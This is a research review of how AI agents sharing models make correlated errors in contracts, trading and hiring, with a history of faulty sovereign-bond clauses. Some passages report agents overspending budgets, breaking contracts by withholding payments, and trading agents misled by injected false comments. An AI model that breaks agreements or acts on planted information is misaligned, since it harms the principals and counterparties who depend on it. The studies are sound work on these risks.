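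Their proof looks at the candidates whom the firms would hire under that best combination. When firms choose for themselves, other firms may hire some of these candidates before their intended employers can. If those candidates account for at least half the value, then at least half the value remains, because they still have jobs. Otherwise, more than half the value is in candidates who are still available when their intended employers choose. Those employers could have switched rankings and done about as well as under the best combination, so if they chose not to, they must already be doing at least that well in total.

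This reassuring result holds only if every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the possible loss has no limit if rankings can break this rule to any degree. A model that regularly mistakes a harmful contract clause for a harmless one would break it, because it would favour the worse offer. The result also limits only the average loss, so a rare and very large loss is still possible.

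### The case for monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the fullest defence of shared algorithms. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring paper, which makes a case against them.

Hedden and Raghavan argue against the worry that if every firm uses one algorithm, an applicant it ranks low will find no work anywhere. The number of jobs stays the same, so with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first may be the best candidate left for the second.

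A single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove, since the results follow directly from one ranking. With ninety algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which the firms hire. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the alternatives to a single algorithm would be as varied as theorists assume. Hiring managers share prejudices, such as overrating attractive candidates, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

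A monoculture can also gain the main advantage of variety by using an ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could only estimate. The ensemble made the best hires in every case, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse than both. The ensemble did best because it used all the firms' information in each decision.

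Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about learning perhaps the most compelling. If everyone relies on one record of past results, a good option that happens to start badly may never be tried again, whereas separate groups would each try it for themselves. They prove that, over a long enough period, users with one shared record are more likely to misjudge which of two options is better. But they point out that large platforms experiment on purpose, and that a few people who ignore the recommendations can supply the missing information. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms again beat a single ordinary one, and an ensemble produced better hires than either.

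Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. They accept that ensembles may be impractical, because someone has to build or consult all the separate algorithms. They leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to later work.

### How far the defence applies to contracts

The argument about hiring depends on a fixed number of jobs, which leaves ten people without work every time. It does not carry over to contracts, because one buyer's unwanted renewal does not save another buyer from the same charge. Only the average number of losers is fixed, and the actual number can be anything from zero to everyone.

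Hedden and Raghavan recognise that in some settings the number of people who succeed is not fixed. One actor can win every film award, for example, so a shared ranking would probably shut more people out. They also note that if firms hired everyone who scored above a threshold, an applicant would be more likely to find work when the firms used different algorithms. An agent that accepts any terms that pass its checks works much like those firms, because its decision does not depend on how many other agents have accepted.

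Competition is also a weaker safeguard for contracts than for hiring. A firm with a different hiring algorithm can find good people whom everyone else has overlooked, but a buyer gains nothing from interpreting a clause with a different model unless that model is more accurate.

The point about detection applies better here. Six thousand complaints about one clause are easier to notice than sixty complaints about each of a hundred clauses. But complaints come only after agents have accepted the clause, and on the carton platform the first unwanted charge appears after a month of orders.

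An ensemble of models could reduce misreadings. Suppose an agent asks three models what a clause means and follows the majority. If each has a 1% chance of misreading it, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three, the majority is wrong about 0.5% of the time, so adding two models only halves the risk. Voting cannot supply a start date that the drafter left out, but disagreement among the models would be a useful warning that the clause is unclear.

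### Two models from finance

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) estimates how much money a group of agents would need in reserve. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They simulate customer-service agents that take 12 steps in each session, any of which could do harm. In 3% of sessions, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, more damaging and harder to undo. They assume that agents on the same base model tend to be attacked together, with a correlation of 0.55.

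The reserve has to cover losses in 99 cases out of 100. A single agent needs a reserve of $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, bad sessions rarely coincide, so each agent needs $153, compared with an average loss of $59. If the 256 agents share a base model, each needs $782, which raises the group's total from about $39,000 to about $200,000.

Nagaraj and Lee write that a group on one model gets essentially no benefit from spreading its risk. But their own figures show some benefit, since $782 is only about a third of what a single agent needs. They chose plausible inputs instead of estimating them from data, so the fivefold gap between agents that share a model and independent agents is an illustration, not a forecast. They also simulated losses triggered by an attack rather than by a badly drafted clause.

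Nagaraj and Lee also prove a more general result that does not depend on these inputs. If a shared fault can hit every agent at once, expected shortfall per agent (the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%) stays above the overall average loss however large the group becomes. On the carton platform, a single template with a 1% chance of a flaw has an expected shortfall of $500 per buyer, whether there are a hundred buyers or a million. If 10,000 buyers each had a separate template, expected shortfall would be about $6 per buyer.

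Giving agents different models does not fully protect them in this theory. If agents follow one another's decisions, and do so more when conditions are bad, their losses become correlated even when every agent has its own model. Problems can also spread directly from agent to agent. If each compromised agent passes the problem to fewer than one other agent on average, the outbreak stays small. If the average is two, the outbreak can reach about 80% of the group.

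Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a financial market in which many institutions trade on AI forecasts with shared errors. In their model, shared errors make prices more volatile, but they multiply the largest losses only when the price also affects the value of the asset itself. A shared error leads many institutions to sell, and the falling price weakens borrowers' credit and collateral. The AI systems then retrain on the worse figures, and their forecasts lead to more selling.

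This feedback multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r). The value of r rises with the share of institutions that use AI, the correlation between their errors and the strength of the feedback. It also rises when trading does less to move prices in the first place. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

Meng and Chen use the quarterly holdings of 10,957 US investment managers. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, the average similarity between the larger managers rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The change is small, and AI may not be the only cause. Quarterly data also can't show whether institutions sell together within a day. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their estimate of the feedback may include ordinary learning by investors.

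Meng and Chen describe a "monoculture trap" that resembles the problem with cautious lawyers. A fund manager who departs from the common strategy and does badly may lose their job, so managers can all end up using the same AI signals even though more variety would be better for the market. Everyday price swings may then shrink while the worst losses grow. A market with one contract template has a similar pattern, and its long quiet periods can make it look safer than it is.

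Most contract terms lack the feedback that drives Meng and Chen's multiplier. One buyer's unwanted renewal does not make the next buyer's renewal more expensive, so the multiplier would not apply to the carton platform. It could apply to clauses that depend on a market price. If thousands of supply contracts let agents cancel when the price of cardboard falls below a set level, the first cancellations could push the price down further and trigger the rest.

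## Experiments on whether AI agents make the same mistakes

When two language models get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, even if different companies built them. Researchers have measured this on exam questions, legal quizzes and forecasts. Nobody appears to have measured it on contract clauses, although some experiments come close. Other experiments show that models from several companies share bad habits when they bargain, sign contracts or trade.

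### How often two models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. The first set came from a public ranking by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the second from Stanford's Helm ranking. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This leaves out the questions both got right, on which any two good models agree.

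Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models that both answered incorrectly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

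More accurate models matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether models shared a company or design. They report that Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each option.

Comparing models with random picking is a weak test of shared errors, because many exam questions have a tempting wrong option that would attract people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. For each question, it estimates how often wrong answers from all the other models coincide, and counts only the agreement between two models above that level. A buyer loses the same $500 whether a clause misleads nearly every model or only two related ones, but the remedy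 differs. The platform should rewrite the clause in the first case, while in the second, a user of one of the two models can switch to another model.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. The number of applicants who get at least one interview can vary in this simulation, so it resembles the contract case more than hiring for a fixed number of jobs does.

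### Results from newer models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about one question in seven.

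Some of the hardest questions were unfair. Two referred to a document that the models did not have, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. The models also answered from memory, while a purchasing agent normally has the contract in front of it. The 87% therefore reflects shared gaps in legal knowledge and shared false beliefs about the law more than shared misreadings of a text.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On one set of questions, the errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44. By the loss formula, six equally popular models with that correlation spread risk only about as well as two models with unrelated errors. When a leading model was paired with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, their errors had a correlation of just 0.07. But the most varied panels of judges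 did not always vote most accurately, presumably because their weaker members made more mistakes.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The events themselves may account for part of the models' correlation, since an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from separate research on other questions.

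The average correlation between models can understate how often they all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, and on 6 of 200 harder ones. On the larger set, the average correlation between two models was 0.46. A standard statistical model based on that figure predicted far fewer questions that all 15 would get wrong. Matching the actual result would have required a correlation of 0.88. The gap remained when the pool included only one model from each company.

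This shows a limit of the loss formula. Its standard deviation depends only on the average correlation between pairs, so it can be correct and still be a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only 16 questions, and some may have a faulty answer key, as one of the Colombian questions did. The models may also have been wrong in different ways.

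### Whether another company's model makes different mistakes

The evidence suggests that using a model from a different company does less than one might expect to help a business avoid its competitors' errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models came from the same company, their rate of matching errors rose by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, from averages of 42% and 60%.

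*Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models from eight families, all of which interpret images as well as text. It shows a clearer difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. Results were more closely correlated within a family, but both correlations were high. Statistically, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

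Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, found almost no difference. They asked six low-cost models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to decide whether a counsellor in a conversation had followed a written rule. The studies use different measures, so the table is best read across each row.

| Study | Measure | Same company or family | Different company or family |
|---|---|---|---|
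| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Correlation of errors | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Correlation of results, right or wrong | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Han and Kim, rules in English | Agreement beyond chance | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Han and Kim, rules in Korean | Agreement beyond chance | 0.697 | 0.687 |

A model's ability may affect which other models it agrees with more than the company that made it does. Manrique and colleagues grouped their models by how often they chose the same option, and the strongest models formed one cluster although they came from different companies. Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. A buyer who wants a model that chooses differently from the strongest ones might therefore have to accept a less capable model.

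These tests all give each model the same question and little else. A deployed agent also has its developer's instructions, its principal's records and perhaps a manager who approves large orders. Differences in these could make agents less likely to share errors, but they would do little if hundreds of businesses bought the same agent and kept its default settings.

### How models read contracts and rules

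*Caveat Lector* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt's finding that when he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, about contracts, its answers depended heavily on how he worded his questions and not at all on the language of the contracts.

Arbel and Hoffman (2023), in *Generative Interpretation*, tested how two later models read the phrase "other affiliates" from a real dispute over a contract with the music company EMI. They asked in 20 ways whether the phrase included companies that became affiliates after the contract was signed, each at ten settings for the randomness of the model's output. Both models most often included the later affiliates, although a New York court had confidently decided otherwise. Agents that acted on the models' reading in thousands of contracts would all have relied on an interpretation that the court rejected. But the test covered only one phrase and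 two old models, and a court's reading is not always the only reasonable one.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, and models with different training mostly gave the same answer.

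The models were almost always right about the missing term when the parties had agreed to something commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

Such expectations could lead many agents to fill the gap in the carton platform's renewal clause in the same way. It is less clear whether they would override written terms. The experiment hid the term, so the models had to guess it, and they did better than any group of people even when the deals were unusual.

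Some current models are still sensitive to wording. Han and Kim wrote each of 12 rules in four ways. The plain requirement and the negated version meant the same thing, as did the version with a condition and the one with an exception. The six models changed their verdict between two versions with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. In a set of short, purpose-built conversations with the rules in Korean, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of such cases.

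In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to apply a Korean rule that a counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The model correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but still decided that the counsellor had broken the rule. A person who checked only the model's facts would have missed the error. Many contract clauses have a similar structure, such as one that renews an order "unless cancelled within 30 days".

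Han and Kim measured only consistency because they had no human verdicts for comparison. Claude wrote all the rules and the purpose-built conversations, and translated 60 conversations between people into Korean, which may have given the Claude judges an advantage. Rules for counsellors are simpler than most contracts, and a buyer with a lot at stake would probably not choose one of the cheapest models.

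### Why an unstable answer can be safer than a stable one

Agents that share a model make more correlated errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time than when its answers vary. If 10,000 agents read the same clause and each has a separate 10% chance of misreading it, about 1,000 buyers lose money on each clause. If the agents share a model that always misreads one clause in ten, all 10,000 buyers lose money on that clause and none do on the other nine.

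Han and Kim sent some requests three times without changing a word, and five of the six models were highly consistent. Repeating a request changed the models' answers much less than the differences between models would suggest, but rephrasing the rule could still reverse a verdict. If every shop phrases its renewal clause differently, a model that is sensitive to wording will misread some clauses and not others. A shared template removes this variation. If the developer of an agent also gives every copy the same instructions, a misreading that depends on the template's wording can cause the same loss for every user.

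Random errors do harm too. An agent that reads the same clause differently on Monday and Tuesday serves its buyer badly, and 1,000 losses are just as bad when they are predictable. But a developer who makes an agent more consistent without making it more accurate replaces frequent small losses with rare large ones.

### The test that nobody appears to have run

No published study appears to measure how often different models give the same wrong reading of the same contract clause. The existing methods could be combined into such a test:

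1. Collect several thousand clauses whose meaning a court has settled or the drafters agree on. Keep ambiguous clauses in a separate group, since they have no wrong reading to count.
2. Write a situation for each clause that requires a definite answer, such as the last day on which the buyer can cancel. Ask the model to work out the date itself, because a list of options would point it towards particular misreadings.
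3. Use the models that purchasing agents run on, with several sets of instructions, and repeat each request.
4. Count the clauses on which two models give the same wrong answer. Compare the number with what their separate error rates, and the appeal of that answer to other models, would predict.
5. Report how often every model fails together, as well as the average for pairs, and weight the results by each model's share of the market.
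6. Repeat the test with complete agents that have company data, spending limits and human approval, to find out how many errors still lead to a purchase.

Suppose two models each misread the date in 10 out of 100 clauses. If their errors were unrelated, they would have about one misread clause in common. If they had six in common and gave the same wrong date for five of them, a buyer who used the second model to check the first would miss those five, or half of the first model's errors.

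A test needs many clauses because the most dangerous errors are rare. If every model misreads one clause in a thousand, a test with 200 clauses has only an 18% chance of including such a clause. With 3,000 clauses, the chance is 95%.

### Agents that bargain and make contracts

Negotiation experiments can reveal habits that models share, but most report how well agents perform rather than how often they fail together. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of real cars, electronics and homes. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two small Qwen models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, with five budgets for the buyer.

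The buyers broke their budgets at rates ranging from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some weaker models also paid more than the listed price when they had money to spare, often after telling the seller their budget. Because overspending depended heavily on the model, a group of buyers using different models would not all have overspent together.

Another weakness, averaged across all nine models, was that buyers with larger budgets bargained less. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across budget levels. Part of the gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price cannot accept a small discount. The rest suggests a common tendency to treat a spending limit as an acceptable price. If so, a platform that gave every agent a generous default budget could make many buyers overpay at once. However, these are old models with simple instructions,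 and they negotiated only the price.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested stronger models on a fuller task. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and the caterer in every combination. They could bargain for up to 50 rounds over dishes, prices, deliveries and payments. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and some supplies did not arrive.

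The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. In one of the two most uncertain versions, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Unless their instructions suggested it, the models did not add clauses for things going wrong, such as letting the caterer substitute a dish of equal value or make up a shortfall the following week. Models from three companies thus left the same gap without copying from a template.

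The gap may have mattered less than theory predicts. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models to include such clauses, the models did, but the contracts were hardly more complete or more likely to succeed.

To study what happens after a contract is signed, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the models 180 prepared contracts and partners that kept their promises. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol acting as a customer, when it typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Rates hardly changed when the contracts were easier to fulfil, but fell to between 3% and 13% when the instructions forbade breaking the contract or gave the agents a reason to protect future business.

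The original instructions told agents only to get the best result for themselves, and the game had no courts, so its rates are weak evidence about real purchases. But the effect of the added instructions matters for shared errors, because if the developer of a popular agent forgot to include such a line, thousands of customers' agents could withhold the last payment in the same circumstances, and a supplier that served many of them could run out of cash.

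*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts in ordinary language with contracts that software could enforce. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models in a board game. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Apart from a few green chips for the start and finish, one player had only red chips and the other had only blue.

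Before moving, the players could agree which squares to pay for on each other's behalf. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into structured data, both players approved it, and the game carried it out automatically. In another, the conversation served as the contract, and the separate model reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the next move.

On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 79% of the time with a structured contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a contract in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares and usually left the players needing a few more trades. With the ordinary-language contract, players proposed and accepted about half as many trades. When they refused a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for structured contracts.

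The players apparently thought that the ordinary-language contract gave them more than it did. This is close to a shared misreading, but Wyse and colleagues averaged the results over six models and did not measure whether the models made mistakes on the same boards. They also ran most combinations only once. Both players were always copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether a different model playing the other side would have noticed the problem.

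When a platform uses one model to convert its merchants' policies into data, a mistake by that model can reach every customer. Structured contracts carry the same risk. In Wyse and colleagues' experiments, a single Qwen model interpreted the agreements in every game, and they found it highly accurate.

### Built-in similarity and deliberate coordination

Agents can act alike because they have the same habits or because they expect to gain from matching one another. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by giving 16 models and 301 people 12 simple tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. In one condition, participants could give any valid answer. In the second, they had to match an unseen partner's answer, and in the third, they had to give a different answer from their partner's. The models included GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude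 Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models, and each model answered every question 50 times in each condition.

The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

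The first row shows built-in similarity, since even two different models chose the same answer far more often than two people did. The second row shows that models can also coordinate without communicating. Only 6% of their answers were 1 when they could name any positive number, but 79% were when they had to match.

The last row matters most for agents that compete for the same limited stock. Copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time on average when they were trying to differ, and copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Using two different models cut the average to 9%. Raising the randomness of the models' output also helped, but it made them worse at matching.

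The models were asked to think thoroughly when instructed to match or differ, but not when instructed to give any valid answer. Some of the change between the first row and the others may therefore come from the extra thought. The comparison between matching and differing does not have this problem, because both sets of instructions included the request.

Naming a city has no wrong answer, so Ballestero and colleagues measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were mistaken. Purchasing agents would also have different budgets, locations and past orders, which could lead them to different suppliers. Agents with similar information might still all choose the same supplier, and a fault in that supplier's terms would then affect them all.

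### A simulated market with shared false information

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put agents in a market where their trades changed the price that everyone saw next. They first asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They then removed the part of each model's response that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its estimated value, and compared what was left.

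The remaining behaviour was more similar among models with higher scores on general tests, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Combining any number of such models would remove only about half of the unexplained variation in a single model's trades. The result fits the findings on exam questions, but it rests on only 21 pairs of models, which are not independent because each model appears in several pairs. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

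In the simulated market, the true value of a single asset rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Language-model agents traded alongside others that bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues ran separate markets for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini 2.0 model. In each, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced the random traders. Acting alike helped because the agents had roughly correct information.

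Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's information in each round, all asserting that the estimated value was 25% to 30% too high and that the agents should trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of only random traders. Among agents that had always traded in the right direction when the comments were mixed, Gemini now did so 68% of the time, Haiku 54% and Sonnet 42%.

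A similar fault could affect contracts if a platform's help page misstated the renewal rule. Every agent that consulted the page could then schedule the cancellation for the wrong day, even if the clause was sound and each agent would have read it correctly without the page. Checking the original terms would catch the error only if the agent trusted them more than the help page.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment does not establish that better models made the market riskier. The large errors appeared only after every agent received the same false comments. Each market contained only one kind of model, so Ross and colleagues did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted the comments. Real traders also have different sources of information, risk limits and people who can stop a trade, and the simulation had none of these.

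## How errors spread and persist in human contracts

Lawyers copy one another's contract language, including its errors, and a faulty clause can stay in use for years after everyone in the market knows about the fault. AI agents take on the same problem when they accept terms that people wrote. The history of human contracts also gives some idea of which faults agents might remove and which they might keep copying.

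In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) dispute the view that bad clauses disappear by themselves. They quote the economists Smith and Warner, who wrote in 1979 that "harmful heuristics, like harmful mutations, will die out". Their evidence against this comes from sovereign bonds, which governments sell to borrow money. Bad clauses ought to be rare in these bonds, because the sums run to billions of dollars and both sides have highly paid lawyers.

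### The pari passu clause

Almost every sovereign bond contains a pari passu clause, from the Latin for "on an equal footing". In it, the government promises that the bond will rank equally with its other debts of the same kind. When a company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank share the money from the sale of its assets. Nobody can liquidate a country, so the clause had no obvious use in a sovereign bond. According to Scott and colleagues, lawyers did not know where it came from, but they thought it harmless and not worth removing.

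It became clear that the clause could do harm in 2000, when a Brussels court granted the investment fund Elliott Associates an order against Peru. Elliott had refused to take part in Peru's restructuring, a deal in which creditors accept less money or wait longer for it. It argued that the clause's promise of equal rank was also a promise of equal payment. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014) reports that in a large majority of later sovereign bond deals, nobody tried to revise the clause to rule out this interpretation.

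In December 2011, a federal court in New York interpreted Argentina's clause in much the same way. The clause said that the bonds ranked equally "in right of payment", words that many other countries' bonds did not contain. Argentina argued that it had only promised not to pass a law lowering the bonds' legal rank. The court ruled that whenever Argentina paid the creditors who had accepted its restructuring, it also had to pay a proportionate amount to the "holdouts" who had refused. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. The holdouts could then block payments to the other creditors, and they eventually forced a settlement worth several billion dollars.

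This was a reinterpretation, and every country with similar wording in bonds under New York law now faced the same risk.

### Why the clause took years to change

Market participants widely condemned the New York ruling, and adding a few words to future bonds would have avoided its effect. But meaningful revisions did not begin until late 2014, according to *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi et al., 2017). In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause.

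In *Variation in Boilerplate* (2017), Choi, Gulati and Scott tracked the wording in 691 bond offerings by 90 governments from June 2011 to December 2016. They included only bonds governed by foreign law, because a government can change its own law to defeat creditors who refuse a debt restructuring.

| Version of the clause | Risk from holdouts after the ruling | Share of offerings, 2011 | Share of offerings, 2016 |
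|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally (the oldest version) | Low | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally "in right of payment" | High | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Either of these, subject to the country's own mandatory law | Lowest | 47.2% | 21.5% |

A fourth version, which expressly promised equal payment, appeared in only 1% of offerings.

Before October 2014, only three governments switched from the "in right of payment" version to the oldest version. Others left the clause unchanged and added a note about it. Of the governments that began with the "in right of payment" version, 24% warned investors about the risk and 19% explained what they understood the clause to mean.

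In October 2014, the people who could change the standard met at Columbia Law School, at the annual meeting of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Changes to the clause then spread quickly. Two of the three researchers had organised the Columbia meeting to find out why nothing was changing, and they say they may have helped end the delay they were studying.

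People in the market gave Choi and colleagues several reasons for waiting. Investors like standard terms, so the first government to change its clause might have had to pay more to borrow. A higher court might still have corrected the ruling. New wording could have suggested that the old wording meant what the court said, which would have hurt governments with many old bonds. The officials and bankers who arranged a bond expected to have left their posts before any default.

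The market could change a clause faster when people understood it. After the Brussels ruling, it changed the rules on how bondholders vote on a restructuring in only about two and a half years, even though those rules fill several pages. Pari passu had no agreed meaning, so lawyers had no common position to support.

The revisions suggest that most of the differences in wording were accidents of copying, rather than signs that governments wanted different things, as the New York courts had assumed. Governments with every version moved towards the oldest one, and twelve dropped the exception for their own law, even though that exception had protected them best against holdouts. The IMF was promoting the oldest version at the time, but it wanted to weaken holdouts, so its pressure doesn't easily explain those twelve cases unless it valued uniformity for its own sake.

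### Seventeen kinds of harmful wording

Scott and colleagues wanted to know whether pari passu was an isolated case. For a decade they followed debt negotiations in countries such as Greece, Ukraine and Sri Lanka, and collected odd wording that one side had used to demand a better deal. They found 17 kinds and called them landmines, because each can go unnoticed for years until a country runs short of money. They then examined 100 sovereign bonds from 2020 to 2022 and found that the average bond contained nine of the 17.

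Eight kinds appear to be deliberate changes that help the borrower. Many bonds, for example, let a trustee who represents the investors correct an obvious mistake in the contract without asking them. A 2012 Zambian bond instead gave this power to the government and its own paying agent. It also let them make any other change that, "in the sole opinion of the Issuer", did not seriously harm investors.

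Another six kinds look like drafting errors. For example, a cross-default clause lets investors demand early repayment if the government fails to pay certain other debts. It normally covers only large foreign debts, but in some bonds the drafter left out that limit, so a dispute over one firefighter's unpaid salary could put a billion-dollar bond into default. Three of the six disappear once someone notices them, but later return. The other three arose when lawyers added a new clause to the standard form without fully adapting the rest.

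The last three kinds, including pari passu, are inherited terms. Lawyers built the modern sovereign bond in the early 1990s, largely from corporate contracts, and some of the clauses they brought over made little sense for a country. The inherited terms and the deliberate changes are now widespread, while the drafting errors are less common.

The average of nine landmines per bond may overstate the danger. The researchers chose the 17 kinds of landmine because they had already caused trouble somewhere, and most bonds never default. Even when the wording gives one side a bargaining point, it doesn't always change the outcome.

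### Why lawyers leave the landmines in place

Scott and colleagues asked 31 leading sovereign debt lawyers where the landmines came from and why they stayed. Some defended the wording as a reasonable compromise. One recalled a government whose lawyers doubted that it could let New York law decide whether officials had properly authorised a loan. The two sides got the deal done by leaving that question out of the clause choosing New York law. The same lawyer worried that such compromises spread to deals that don't need them.

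Others called the landmines embarrassing mistakes and blamed lawyers with little experience of sovereign debt. But junior lawyers rarely dare to change a standard form, so the researchers suspect the mistakes come from senior corporate lawyers who are new to sovereign bonds and don't realise how much they don't know. Some changes are unavoidable, for instance when a new bank brings its own form. One interviewee described a London firm that had combined New York and English clauses into a "dog's breakfast", which then reappeared in deal after deal.

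Even a lawyer who spots a mistake may be unable to fix it. One expert pointed out an error to a young lawyer on the other side, who had no authority to change his firm's form. The expert decided he had done his duty by mentioning it, and the error stayed.

Few of the people involved have a reason to spend money on a better clause. Government officials want to borrow now and may have left office before a default. The banks that arrange the sale hold the bonds only briefly and earn their fees when the deal closes. Investors, who bear much of the risk, have no lawyer of their own in the negotiation, and the government often chooses and pays the banks' lawyers. The interviewed lawyers said they would gladly bill for the extra work, but that neither side's clients would allow it.

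The few real experts remove some errors, because they also work on restructurings and know which clauses cause trouble later. But an expert who represents the government has no reason to remove a troublesome clause that helps it. This may explain why drafting errors are less common than deliberate changes.

### A gap that begins in the first draft

Sovereign bonds are unusual contracts because the eventual investors don't negotiate them. In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2019) studied ordinary business deals and a much simpler clause, taught in the first year of law school, that names the court or arbitrator who will hear any dispute.

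Leaving out a clause on where the parties can sue can be expensive. The phone company Sprint had agreements with ten regional partners that did not specify where they could sue to stop a breach. When Sprint announced a merger with Nextel in 2004, partners sued in both Delaware and Illinois. According to Nyarko, the parallel cases became so costly that Sprint ended them by buying eight of the ten partners, one for $4.3 billion.

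Nyarko collected 507,852 contracts that 18,641 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2000 and 2016. He labelled a sample of 48,949 paragraphs by hand and used most of it to train a program to recognise dispute clauses. The program correctly classified 99.88% of the remaining labelled paragraphs. Only 44% of the contracts had a dispute clause, although 75% specified which state's or country's law applied.

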